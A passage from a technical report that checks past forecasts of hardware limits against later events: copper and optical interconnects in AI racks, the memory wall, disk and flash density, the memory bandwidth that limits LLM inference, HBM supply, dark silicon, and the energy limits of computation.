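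Ho and colleagues made the best forecast overall, since chips did become modular and long wires did not set the clock rate. But heat contributed more to the change than wire delay did, so they deserve only part of the credit for predicting it. Agarwal and colleagues, who modelled wires but not heat, did not foresee that clock rates would stop rising.

Short wires have since performed worse than Ho and colleagues hoped. In a very thin wire, electrons scatter off the edges, which they expected to raise the resistivity of copper by up to about 10%. In wires around 20 nanometres wide, the resistivity is more than double that of bulk copper. Chipmakers are still finding ways round this. Intel's 18A process, for example, moves the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. But Bohr's concern about the finest wires has lasted longer than the reply to it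 suggested.

### A limit for electrical cables

Between chips, signals travel along circuit boards and cables, where high frequencies cause an additional problem. A rapidly changing current flows only near the surface of a conductor, within about 2 microns in copper at 1 gigahertz. This raises the resistance, and the sharp edges of each pulse smear into the next one. Miller and Özaktas (1997), in *Limit to the Bit-Rate Capacity of Electrical Interconnects*, showed that the total bit rate of simple lines depends almost entirely on their proportions:

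bit rate ≈ 10¹⁵ × cross-section area ÷ length²

in bits per second. "Simple" means that the sender switches a voltage on or off and the receiver does little to clean up the signal. Replacing one thick cable with many thin ones makes no difference if the total area stays the same. Nor does miniaturisation, because halving every dimension divides both the area and the squared length by four.

They gave the example of cables between two cabinets in the same room. A bundle with a cross-section of 0.1 square metres, about 30 centimetres on each side, and a length of 10 metres can carry

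10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ 10² = 10¹² bits per second,

or 1 terabit per second (Tb/s). They forecast that machines would run into the limit as the total traffic on their internal networks reached between 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s) and 1 Tb/s.

Optical fibre has no comparable limit. Miller and Özaktas noted that a fibre 15 kilometres long easily carries 100 million bits per second, while a simple electrical line of that size could carry less than one bit every ten seconds under the formula. They recommended optical links but also listed ways to increase the capacity of copper cables. Repeaters work for cables too. A sender can use several voltage levels, so that each pulse carries more than one bit. Equalisation weakens the frequencies that a cable transmits well until they match those it transmits badly, which removes the smearing but makes the signal fainter. This technique raises the constant in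 the formula from 10¹⁵ to about 10¹⁷ for practical cables.

### Copper in AI systems

AI hardware has far exceeded the range in that forecast. NVIDIA says the links between the 72 GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack have a total bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second. This is about 2,080 terabits per second (Tb/s), or two thousand times the upper end of the range. All of these links are copper, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis.

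The formula still holds for the lines it describes. If the cables in such a rack are a metre long, simple lines would need a total cross-section of about 2 square metres, which is more than the rack's floor area. With equalisation, the same traffic needs about 0.02 square metres, a bundle 14 centimetres on each side. Engineers therefore got past the limit largely with the methods that Miller and Özaktas had listed. For instance, Sun's summary of the Rubin hardware lists network cards that use four voltage levels on each 200 Gb/s lane (a single channel of a link).

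The same calculation for one lane suggests copper has much less room left. A cable one metre long with a cross-section of 2 square millimetres could carry 2 Gb/s as a simple line and about 200 Gb/s with equalisation, which is roughly the speed of the fastest lanes in AI systems in 2025 and 2026. Under this formula, copper's maximum speed depends on the cable's length. Each doubling of the lane speed shortens the longest workable cable by a factor of about 1.4, so a forecast that copper will "run out" at some speed means little unless it also states a distance.

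The next doubling has proved difficult. SemiAnalysis reports that each Rubin GPU has 36 custom "400G" links, which double the bandwidth of the previous generation. Patel and colleagues describe the links' speed as 224 Gb/s in both directions, and write that Nvidia cannot move to 448 Gb/s in one direction for Feynman, a later generation. They cite limited space at the chip's edge, signal reach and power. This is an outside analysis of products still years away, but it is better evidence of a nearby ceiling than the 1997 forecast because it concerns a specific step engineers have tried to take.

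A failure at one company is weaker evidence of a hardware limit. The AI chip start-up Groq never sold its second chip because its links could not reach their advertised 112 Gb/s. Other companies' links were already running at that speed or faster, so the fault lay in the design.

### Optical links move towards the chip

AI data centres already use light for longer distances. Usually, the switch chip, which directs traffic between GPUs, sends an electrical signal across a circuit board to a pluggable module at the front of the box, and the module converts it to light. NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss on this path at up to 22 decibels for a 200 Gb/s channel. At that loss, less than 1% of the power arrives. This is close to the 20 decibels used in Miller and Özaktas's estimate for equalised lines.

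Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres. According to NVIDIA, this cuts signal loss to about 4 decibels and power per interface from 30 watts to as little as 9 watts.

| Where the signal becomes light | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pluggable module at the front of the switch | Long-established |
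| Package of the switch chip | In production |
| Silicon base that carries the compute chips | Prototype, for systems after 2028 |

Nvidia had planned to sell its first co-packaged switches in early 2026, and *Spectrum-X Photonics* dates their first production use at the cloud company Lambda to June. In November, Lambda announced that the switches connected more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec (Rojas 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). In Lambda's tests, delays were 3.8% shorter than with pluggable modules at rack scale and 10.1% shorter in a larger group of racks. The optical parts ran at 36°C instead of 51°C. Throughput was the same, so the main gains so far are in power and reliability. Even an ideal optical link would leave some delay, which sets a separate limit on the largest training runs.

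Copper is still the standard inside the rack. Patel and colleagues sum up Nvidia's approach as copper where possible and optics where necessary. They expect Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, to use copper within each rack and optical links only in a low-volume system that joins eight racks. Nvidia's chief executive has described the largest Feynman system as entirely optical, but Patel and colleagues still expect copper inside its racks because optical parts are harder to manufacture, more expensive and less proven.

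The prototype in the table's last row would bring light closest to the processors. It moves the converter from the package onto the silicon that carries the compute chips, which would fit more bandwidth into the same space and use less power (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia unveils OOI CPO prototype for post-2028 AI needs*). Miller and Özaktas were already recommending optical links for crowded machines three decades ago, so 2028 seems the earliest plausible date for this step, and copper will probably carry most traffic within racks until then.

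## Memory: speed, density and the memory wall

In 1995, two computer scientists forecast that the link between a processor and its main memory would soon make faster processors pointless. Memory response times improved only slightly, as they predicted, but most programs kept getting faster. A related problem now limits how fast AI systems can generate text.

### Latency, bandwidth and capacity

Main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as a charge on a capacitor accessed through a single transistor. DRAM is denser and cheaper than the six-transistor SRAM on a processor, but slower. Latency is the time one request takes, bandwidth is the amount of data that arrives per second, and capacity is the amount the memory holds. Machanick, in *Approaches to Addressing the Memory Wall*, notes that bandwidth is usually easier to improve than latency. For example, adding wires and reading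 many cells at once delivers more data per second but doesn't shorten the time each request takes.

The table shows how far the three had drifted apart by 2017, according to *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017).

| Property of DRAM | Improvement over two decades | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 128 times | 27% |
| Bandwidth | 20 times | 16% |
| Latency | 1.3 times | 1.3% |

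Two people could therefore describe the same chips as improving by 27% a year or by 1%, depending on which property they meant.

Latency improved so little partly because of long wires. In a DRAM chip, many cells share a wire called a bitline, which connects them to the amplifier that reads them. Longer bitlines slow access, as *Exploiting Row-Level Temporal Locality in DRAM* (2018) explains. They also make memory cheaper because more cells share each amplifier, and manufacturers mostly chose low cost. *Tiered-Latency DRAM* (2018) reports that over 11 years the cost per bit fell by a factor of 16, while two main components of latency fell by only 26% and 31%.

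### The forecast of 1995

Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, started from the standard formula for the average time a processor waits for data. A cache is a small, fast memory near the processor that keeps copies of data it is likely to need again. If the cache can answer a share p of all requests,

average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

"Hitting the Memory Wall" (Wulf and McKee, 1995) measured time in instructions, with a cache access always taking one instruction. It assumed an ideal cache, which misses only when a program requests data it has never used before, and put these "compulsory" misses at 1% of requests. A DRAM access initially took four times as long as a cache access. Processors were getting faster by 80% a year and DRAM by 7%, so this ratio grew by a factor of about 1.68 (1.80 ÷ 1.07) each year.

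After ten years, a DRAM access would take 4 × (1.80 ÷ 1.07)¹⁰ ≈ 726 instruction times, and the average access

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 726 = 8.25.

Wulf and McKee projected that the average memory access would take 1.52 instruction times in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. At least one instruction in five refers to memory, so once the average access takes more than five instruction times, memory can't keep up and a faster processor no longer finishes the work any sooner. They called this point the wall, and on these assumptions the average reaches it in late 2003.

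Better caches would not have delayed the memory wall much, because the gap between processor and memory speeds grows exponentially. Cutting the cache miss rate from 1% to 0.2% would have postponed the wall by only about three years.

Wulf and McKee wrote that people had spent thirty years predicting an end to the growth in computer performance, and that every such prediction had failed because of an unstated assumption. They added that their own prediction of the memory wall was "probably wrong too."

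### Why most programs got past the wall

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Ertl identifies the assumption of a fixed miss rate as the main error. A compulsory miss happens the first time a program accesses a piece of data, so the number of these misses depends on how much memory the program uses and hardly at all on how many instructions it executes. If a program uses one gigabyte and the memory delivers one gigabyte per second, reading everything once takes a second, whether the program runs for a minute or a day.

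Designers can also reduce compulsory misses by enlarging the blocks in which a cache fetches data, so that each miss brings in more neighbouring data. Ertl notes that blocks grew from 16 bytes in Intel's 486 processor to 128 bytes in the second-level cache of the Pentium 4. Ertl accepts that the gap was widening and that some programs would run into the memory wall, but does not accept that every program eventually must.

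The outcome supports this objection, because the gap became as wide as Wulf and McKee expected and programs still kept getting faster. Machanick calculated in 2002 that a 2-gigahertz processor at peak speed could complete roughly 300 to 500 instructions in one DRAM cycle. Extrapolating the 1995 growth rates gives about 150 for that year. With a miss rate of 1%, a gap of 300 to 500 implies an average access of four to six instruction times, so ordinary programs should already have been at or near the wall. Yet by Hennessy and Patterson's figures, the speed of single programs grew by 23% a year from 2003 to 2011.

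Misses therefore either occurred less than 1% of the time or caused less delay than the formula implies, and probably both. Caches grew to tens of megabytes. Processors also began to execute other instructions while they waited, and to handle several memory requests at once. The formula adds the full latency for every miss, but if ten requests overlap completely, each one effectively adds a tenth of that delay.

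Prefetching, which loads data before the program asks for it, has a more mixed record. Jacob and Mudge recall in *Retrospective* that researchers around 2000 thought it was a very good idea for servers, while manufacturers routinely shipped servers with it switched off. The researchers had tested it on simulated memory that could handle any number of requests at once. With a realistic memory model, prefetching slowed servers down. Wulf and McKee had dismissed it because programs were already using all the available bandwidth, but bandwidth then grew quickly, as DRAM interfaces went from tens of megahertz in the mid-1990s to more than a gigahertz with DDR3.

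Wulf and McKee had also extrapolated from processor speed growing faster than memory speed, but heat made clock rates level off after 2004, and memory latency measured in clock cycles stopped climbing. *Tiered-Latency DRAM* puts an access at hundreds of cycles, whereas the 1995 rates imply nearly 10,000 instruction times by 2010.

So their forecast was right about the hardware but wrong about its effect on most software. They were even too optimistic about DRAM, whose latency improved by 1% to 3% a year instead of 7%. Programs that access large amounts of data in an unpredictable order do spend much of their time waiting for memory, as the forecast implied.

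### DRAM and flash density

DRAM density is still growing, but more slowly. Each capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, which becomes harder as the cell shrinks. Mutlu (2019), a researcher in computer memory, warned at an industry conference that DRAM scaling was in jeopardy. The warning is hard to score because it is so general, but its direction was right. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but that quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take more than ten.

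A more specific forecast concerned flash memory, which keeps its data without power. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim compared 13 storage technologies that might replace hard disks. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (Zyga, 2009) reported their conclusion that flash would reach technical limits before 2020 and could not scale further.

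Manufacturers did stop shrinking flat flash cells in the mid-2010s, at about 15 nanometres, but by then they had begun to stack cells vertically. *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors* (McLellan, 2017) reports a talk in which Paolo Gargini, the chairman of the industry roadmap, pointed out that stacked flash uses a less demanding process than the most advanced flat flash. Density kept rising after flat cells reached their limit, even though the printed features became coarser. Ma and Patterson write that flash capacity still doubles every three years.

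DRAM makers have not yet found a way to stack memory cells as cheaply as flash makers do. A flash factory deposits many layers and then etches holes through all of them together, so an extra layer adds relatively little cost. DRAM makers instead stack finished chips, each of which still costs as much to make. This fits more memory beside a processor but does not make each bit cheaper.

### One disk limit and one disk extrapolation

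Hard disks provide a useful contrast, because one well-known forecast was far too pessimistic and another far too optimistic. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. If the grains are too small, heat can flip their magnetisation and erase the data. Engineers measure the safety margin as

stability = magnetic energy per unit of volume × grain volume ÷ thermal energy

Weller and Doerner found that data began to decay when this ratio fell to about 35. Making a grain 20% smaller in every dimension roughly halves both its volume and the ratio. A material with more magnetic energy per unit of volume raises the ratio again, but the write head then needs a stronger field.

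In *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities* (1997), Charap, Lu and He simulated this trade-off and projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch, often quoted as 40. The bound applied to longitudinal recording, in which the magnetisation lies flat along the disk, and depended on the fields that existing heads could produce.

Manufacturers passed it without changing the recording method. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond* reports longitudinal disks with more than 50 gigabits per square inch in products and 100 in laboratories. To go much further, the industry turned the magnetisation upright, which allowed stronger writing fields. It later added a laser that briefly heats each spot so the head can write on a material that would otherwise resist it. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham,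 2026) traces these changes for Seagate.

In March 2026, Seagate (2026) announced drives with more than 4 terabytes per disk. Each disk has roughly 17 square inches of usable surface across its two sides, so the density is nearly 2 terabits per square inch, about 50 times the 1997 bound.

In an optimistic 2009 forecast, Kryder and Kim calculated that if disks kept improving at their current pace, a small drive with two 2.5-inch disks would hold more than 14 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. At the time, a 500-gigabyte drive cost about $100. Their forecast therefore required the cost per terabyte to fall by a factor of 70 in 11 years, or about a third every year.

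The trend broke almost immediately. DSHR's Blog (2016), which covers data storage, dates the slowdown to 2010, before the 2011 floods in Thailand disrupted disk production. By 2014 storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. The density forecast implied 7 terabytes on each small disk by 2020. Seagate's 4-terabyte disks of 2026 have about twice the area, so their density is still less than a third of the forecast.

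Manufacturers made up some of the difference by fitting more disks into each drive. Horizon Technology, which trades in storage equipment, notes that Seagate's largest drive grew from 6 terabytes in 2014 to 18 in 2020. Near-term targets have slipped too. Physics World reported that Seagate was aiming for 50-terabyte drives by 2026, but in August 2026 TechSpot gave the date as late 2027.

Kryder and Kim were thus too optimistic about disks and too pessimistic about flash, and the errors partly cancelled out. They concluded that disks would still be the cheapest way to store large amounts of data in 2020. DSHR's Blog (2020) reported that the vast majority of bytes shipped were still on hard disks.

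### Why bandwidth limits text generation

The memory wall is being discussed again in AI, where the problem is mainly bandwidth. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents current AI bottlenecks as confirmation of Wulf and McKee's prediction. But Wulf and McKee predicted that latency would hold back ordinary programs, so AI's bandwidth problem does not settle whether they were right.

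The useful measure here is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that a program performs for each byte it moves from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations ÷ bytes moved

A chip's speed on a task cannot exceed either its peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the task's intensity, the number of operations performed per byte read from memory. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second and read about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, a ratio of about 280 operations per byte. A task with a lower intensity leaves some of the arithmetic units idle.

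A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is only about 1 operation per byte.

A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes. For each token, a B200 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most 57 tokens per second for a single user. Its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling the chip's FLOP/s would make almost no difference to its speed.

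Gholami and colleagues measured the effect by running two older models, GPT-2 and BERT-Base, on an Intel server processor. The models need similar numbers of operations, but BERT-Base processes a whole text at once, while GPT-2 generates text token by token. GPT-2 took much longer because it moved far more data.

Operators can raise the intensity by serving many users together (batching), since each weight the chip reads is then used for all of them. But the model also stores intermediate results for each user's text, called the key-value cache, and has to reread them for every new token. Batching doesn't spread these reads across users, because each user has a separate cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that the cache takes up 43 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model with a 128,000-token text. Ten such users need 430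 gigabytes, three times as much as the weights.

Developers have therefore changed the models to suit the hardware. In the Llama model, each group of eight attention heads shares one set of stored results, which cuts the cache to an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their size to a quarter.

Most training does much more computation per byte read from memory than text generation does, because the chip processes many tokens at once, as it also does when reading a user's prompt. A bandwidth limit therefore affects the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. This difference is smaller for reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before answering, and for training methods in which a model learns from its own output.

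### Arithmetic has grown faster than memory

The table converts several studies' measurements of the gap into growth per year. The first row uses Gholami and colleagues' figures for server hardware over about twenty years, and the second uses Ma and Patterson's figures for Nvidia's GPUs. The third row uses figures from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), and the fourth uses figures from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*.

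| Hardware | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, about twenty years | 73% | 26% | |
| Nvidia GPUs, 64-bit, 2012–2022 | 55% | 33% | |
| 47 AI chips, up to 2023 | 35% | 19% | 19% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, up to 2025 | 62% | 23% | 23% |

The rates differ because the studies cover different chips and number formats. The 62% in the last row includes a large one-off gain from tensor cores. In all four rows, though, arithmetic throughput grew substantially faster than bandwidth.

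The difference is even larger per dollar. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, 16-bit operations per dollar grew by 41% a year, close to the 1.4 times a year that AI forecasters use for price-performance. Bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% a year, a rate that doubles it in about nine years instead of two. A forecaster who applies the 1.4 figure to the cost of generating text could greatly overestimate how much hardware reduces that cost, although better software offsets some of the error.

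About a decade ago, Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by designing chips that kept everything in fast on-chip SRAM. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the SRAM and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

### High-bandwidth memory and the shortage

AI chips mostly rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack is several DRAM chips on top of one another, right beside the processor and connected to it by a thousand or more data lines. Jacob and Mudge call this a low-tech solution, because the extra bandwidth comes from packaging and the DRAM cells themselves are ordinary. Ma and Patterson list the maximum values for each generation of HBM.

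| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 GB/s | 4 GB |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 GB/s | 8 GB |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 GB/s | 24 GB |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 GB/s | 48 GB |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 GB/s | 64 GB |

Bandwidth per stack has grown by about 24% a year since 2013, with no sign of stopping in the newest generation. HBM4 doubled the number of data lines to 2,048, but each line runs slightly slower than HBM3E's maximum.

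Cost is a more serious concern. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. Ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved in price on both measures between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson expect this divergence to outlast the current shortage.

One proposed workaround is to stack flash the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack of this "high-bandwidth flash" could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as a comparable HBM4 stack, and deliver data equally fast. Flash responds slowly and wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit a model's fixed weights but not its constantly changing key-value cache.

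The 2026 memory shortage is a separate problem. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM supply by value and a similar share of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. Memory and packaging were therefore the main bottlenecks for AI chip production. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, puts HBM at 63% of component spending in late 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

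The demand has spread to ordinary memory because HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as standard DDR5, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, so average prices must have risen about 4.5-fold. *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) explains that higher prices for ordinary memory give SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, leverage to charge more for HBM4.

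None of this shows that memory technology has reached a physical limit. At a physical limit, new generations would be no better than old ones, but HBM4 arrived during the shortage with higher bandwidth and capacity. Total supply is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached 70 million terabytes per second and is growing 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from selling more chips, because bandwidth per chip rises much more slowly.

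A shortage can still hold back AI for several years, because AI developers can't buy memory that hasn't been made, whatever their budget. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. Industry sources quoted by Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. Manufacturers are deliberately restricting shipments, so part of the shortage is a commercial decision. Memory makers have often responded to high prices by building too many factories, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, already warns of future overcapacity.

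## Energy per operation: from dark silicon to AI chips

After Dennard scaling ended, each new process node gave designers more transistors than a chip could power at once. Once a chip reaches its heat limit, it can do more operations per second only if each one takes less energy. In 2011 a group of computer architects forecast that by 2024 more than half of a processor's core area would have to stay switched off. Their forecast for the total speed of ordinary processors was fairly close. AI chips have improved far more, mostly through changes the forecast didn't cover, and some of those changes can't be repeated.

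### The dark silicon forecast

"Dark silicon" is the part of a chip that stays off because the whole chip can't be powered or used at once. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, combined three models to estimate how much dark silicon there would be.

The device model gave the area, clock rate and power of a circuit at each node from 45 to 8 nm. The team ran it with two sets of numbers, one from the 2010 edition of the industry roadmap and a more conservative one from a researcher named Borkar. For the core model, they collected data on 152 real processors and fitted curves to the best of the 45 nm ones. The curves gave the smallest area and the lowest power that a core of a given speed needs. The multicore model then filled a chip with such cores and calculated how fast 12 parallel test programs would run on it, allowing for caches,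 memory bandwidth and the share of each program that can't run in parallel.

The team fixed the budget for cores at 111 square millimetres and 125 watts, which is what four cores of Intel's Nehalem processor used in 2008. For the simplest design, with identical cores,

number of cores = the smaller of (111 ÷ area per core) and (125 ÷ power per core).

One of their examples is a core from an Intel 45 nm chip that takes up 22.3 square millimetres and uses 15.6 watts. The area budget holds about five of these cores and the power budget could run eight, so area is the constraint. With the roadmap's numbers, the same core at 8 nm takes up 0.71 square millimetres and uses 1.88 watts. The area budget then holds 156 cores, but the power budget can run only 67, so 57% of the area is dark.

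Across the test programs, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues expected 21% of the chip's area to be dark at 22 nm and more than 50% at 8 nm.

| Forecast for the 8 nm node, compared with 45 nm | Roadmap numbers | Conservative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2018 |
| Clock rate | 3.85 times | 1.34 times |
| Power per core | 0.12 times | 0.22 times |
| Average speedup, ordinary cores | 7.9 times | 3.7 times |
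| Average speedup, GPU-like cores | 2.7 times | 2.4 times |

Doubling performance with each of the five generations would have multiplied it by 32. The paper's "nearly 24-fold" shortfall is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and the ratio between them is about four.

Power was only part of the problem. When the team raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the 12 programs still gained no more than tenfold, because too little of their work could run in parallel. Much of the dark area was therefore cores that the software couldn't have used anyway. By contrast, the best design for ray tracing, a graphics task, had 4,864 cores at 8 nm, and only 8% of its area was dark.

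### Ordinary processors since 2011

We can roughly check the speedup. Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates imply that single programs ran about three times as fast in 2015 as in 2008. If growth then slowed to 5% a year, they ran about 4.5 times as fast by 2024 as in 2008. AMD's largest mainstream desktop processor of 2024 had 16 cores instead of four. By Amdahl's law, the extra cores make a program 2.1 times faster if 90% of it is parallel and 2.6 times faster if 95% is. Multiplying the two gains gives a total speedup of 9 to 12 times.

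The forecast of 7.9 times was somewhat low, although the 2024 chip had a higher power rating, 170 watts against 130. It was much closer than the 32 times expected from extrapolation. The conservative forecast, which Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues considered more realistic, was too low.

Two errors partly cancelled out. The roadmap's numbers put the clock rate of the example core at nearly 12 GHz in 2024, about twice what desktop chips reached, but designers got more work out of each clock cycle than the 2011 curves allowed.

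The dark share is harder to check because chipmakers used the spare area for caches and for special-purpose circuits that work only some of the time. They also lower the clock speed when all cores are busy.

The team's economic warning was wrong. They thought Moore's law might end within three to five years because extra transistors would no longer be worth buying. Buyers kept paying for more, and AI gave them a use for as many as factories could make.

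### Where AI chips found their gains

The forecast was that GPU-like chips would become only 2.7 times faster by 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 of 2016, even after adjusting for shorter number formats. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecast held power constant and covered general-purpose programs. AI computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which is closer to ray tracing than to the 12 test programs, and the forecast's model didn't include specialised units.

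A specialised chip can use more of its silicon for arithmetic and less for control circuits, which fetch instructions and decide what happens next. Slides by John Hennessy at Stanford University compare a core of Intel's Skylake processor with the second version of Google's TPU, a chip built for AI. Arithmetic takes up 21% of the Skylake core and 39% of the TPU, while control circuits take up 30% of the Skylake core and 2% of the TPU.

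In a talk, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributed a thousandfold gain in single-GPU speed on AI tasks over about ten years to four factors, according to Nvidia's account on TechPowerUp.

| Source of the gain | Factor | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | Very little below 4 bits |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5 | Little, once overhead is small |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | More, but slowly |
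| Skipping weights that are zero | 2 | Little, and many models can't use it |

Shorter numbers helped so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers grows with the square of their length. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the circuit 16 times smaller. By the same rule, going from 8 bits to 4 should have given another factor of four, but NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports gains of 1.9 times in training a large Llama model and 3 times in peak speed when running models. The DeepSeek-R1 model stayed within about 1% of its 8-bit results on most tests. Few people expect going to 2 bits to work as well, because a 2-bit number can take only four values.

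Matrix units such as tensor cores save energy differently, by performing many multiplications per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction can take much more energy than a single multiplication, but when the instruction covers many multiplications, this overhead adds little to the energy of each one. Beyond that point, making instructions larger saves very little.

Chipmakers can also raise performance by using more silicon and more power, but each increase adds cost. The die of Nvidia's 2022 H100 measured 814 square millimetres, close to the most that a lithography machine can expose at once, so Nvidia put two large dies in each GPU of the next generation. It also raised the power from 700 watts for the H100 to about 1,200 for the GB200. Chipmakers can keep adding dies and watts as long as customers can cool the chips. Neither reduces the silicon or energy needed per operation,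 so they raise a chip's performance much more than its price-performance.

### The floor on energy

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, so each one takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 250 million times Landauer's bound. An operation erases more than one bit, but nowhere near 250 million.

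Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap standard chip technology could close. (Anson Ho is not the Ho who modelled on-chip wires in 2001.) The paper considers three sources of energy use.

If a transistor stored a bit with an energy close to Landauer's bound, thermal noise would keep flipping the bit. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and published estimates of the minimum energy per switch range from about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. Real chips also need control circuits. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplication itself requires. They therefore allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per operation.

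**Wires.** Each operation also has to charge wires, which takes

energy = capacitance per metre × length × number of wires × voltage².

Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, so most of the savings would have to come from shorter wires and lower voltages. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts. Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 to 0.6 volts realistic, compared with about 0.7 today. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 would cut the energy by a factor of 12, but it would make the transistors much slower.

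Roadmaps from the early 2000s predicted that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of that decade. It didn't, and fin-shaped transistors then cut leakage by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors, the number in an H100, would leak 520 watts at the rate of older planar designs and about 0.01 watts with fins. They leave leakage out of the final estimate.

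They then drew values at random from each range thousands of times and added up the energy. The middle estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times the circuitry, so dividing by 16 gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

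Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measures the trend at a constant 16-bit precision. At 40% a year, chips would reach the middle estimate in 2038, about 16 years after the H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of 2033 to 2043.

The division by 16 matters a lot because actual chips only double their speed, or slightly more, when the numbers get half as long. A GB300 performs about 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, and the same estimate would allow more than a 400-fold improvement on that figure.

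The estimate understates the energy needed to move data, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Reading one bit from DRAM takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so fetching a 16-bit number uses over 100 times as much energy as an H100 operation. Programs that rarely reuse their data will therefore stop gaining efficiency much earlier. On the other hand, the estimate excludes optical and analogue chips. It also excludes reversible ("adiabatic") circuits, which recover most of the energy stored in a transistor instead of turning it into heat. Landauer's bound doesn't apply to operations that erase no information.

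Forecasts of such limits are hard to score. In 2005, Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. The H100 reaches about 50 billion. Ho and colleagues think it unclear whether later GPUs contradict the forecast, because the H100 doesn't use 2005 technology and Frank gave no range of uncertainty.

A limit on energy efficiency would affect the price of computing only gradually. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at American industrial prices. If efficiency stopped improving, hardware would have to become about ten times cheaper per operation before electricity cost as much as the chip.

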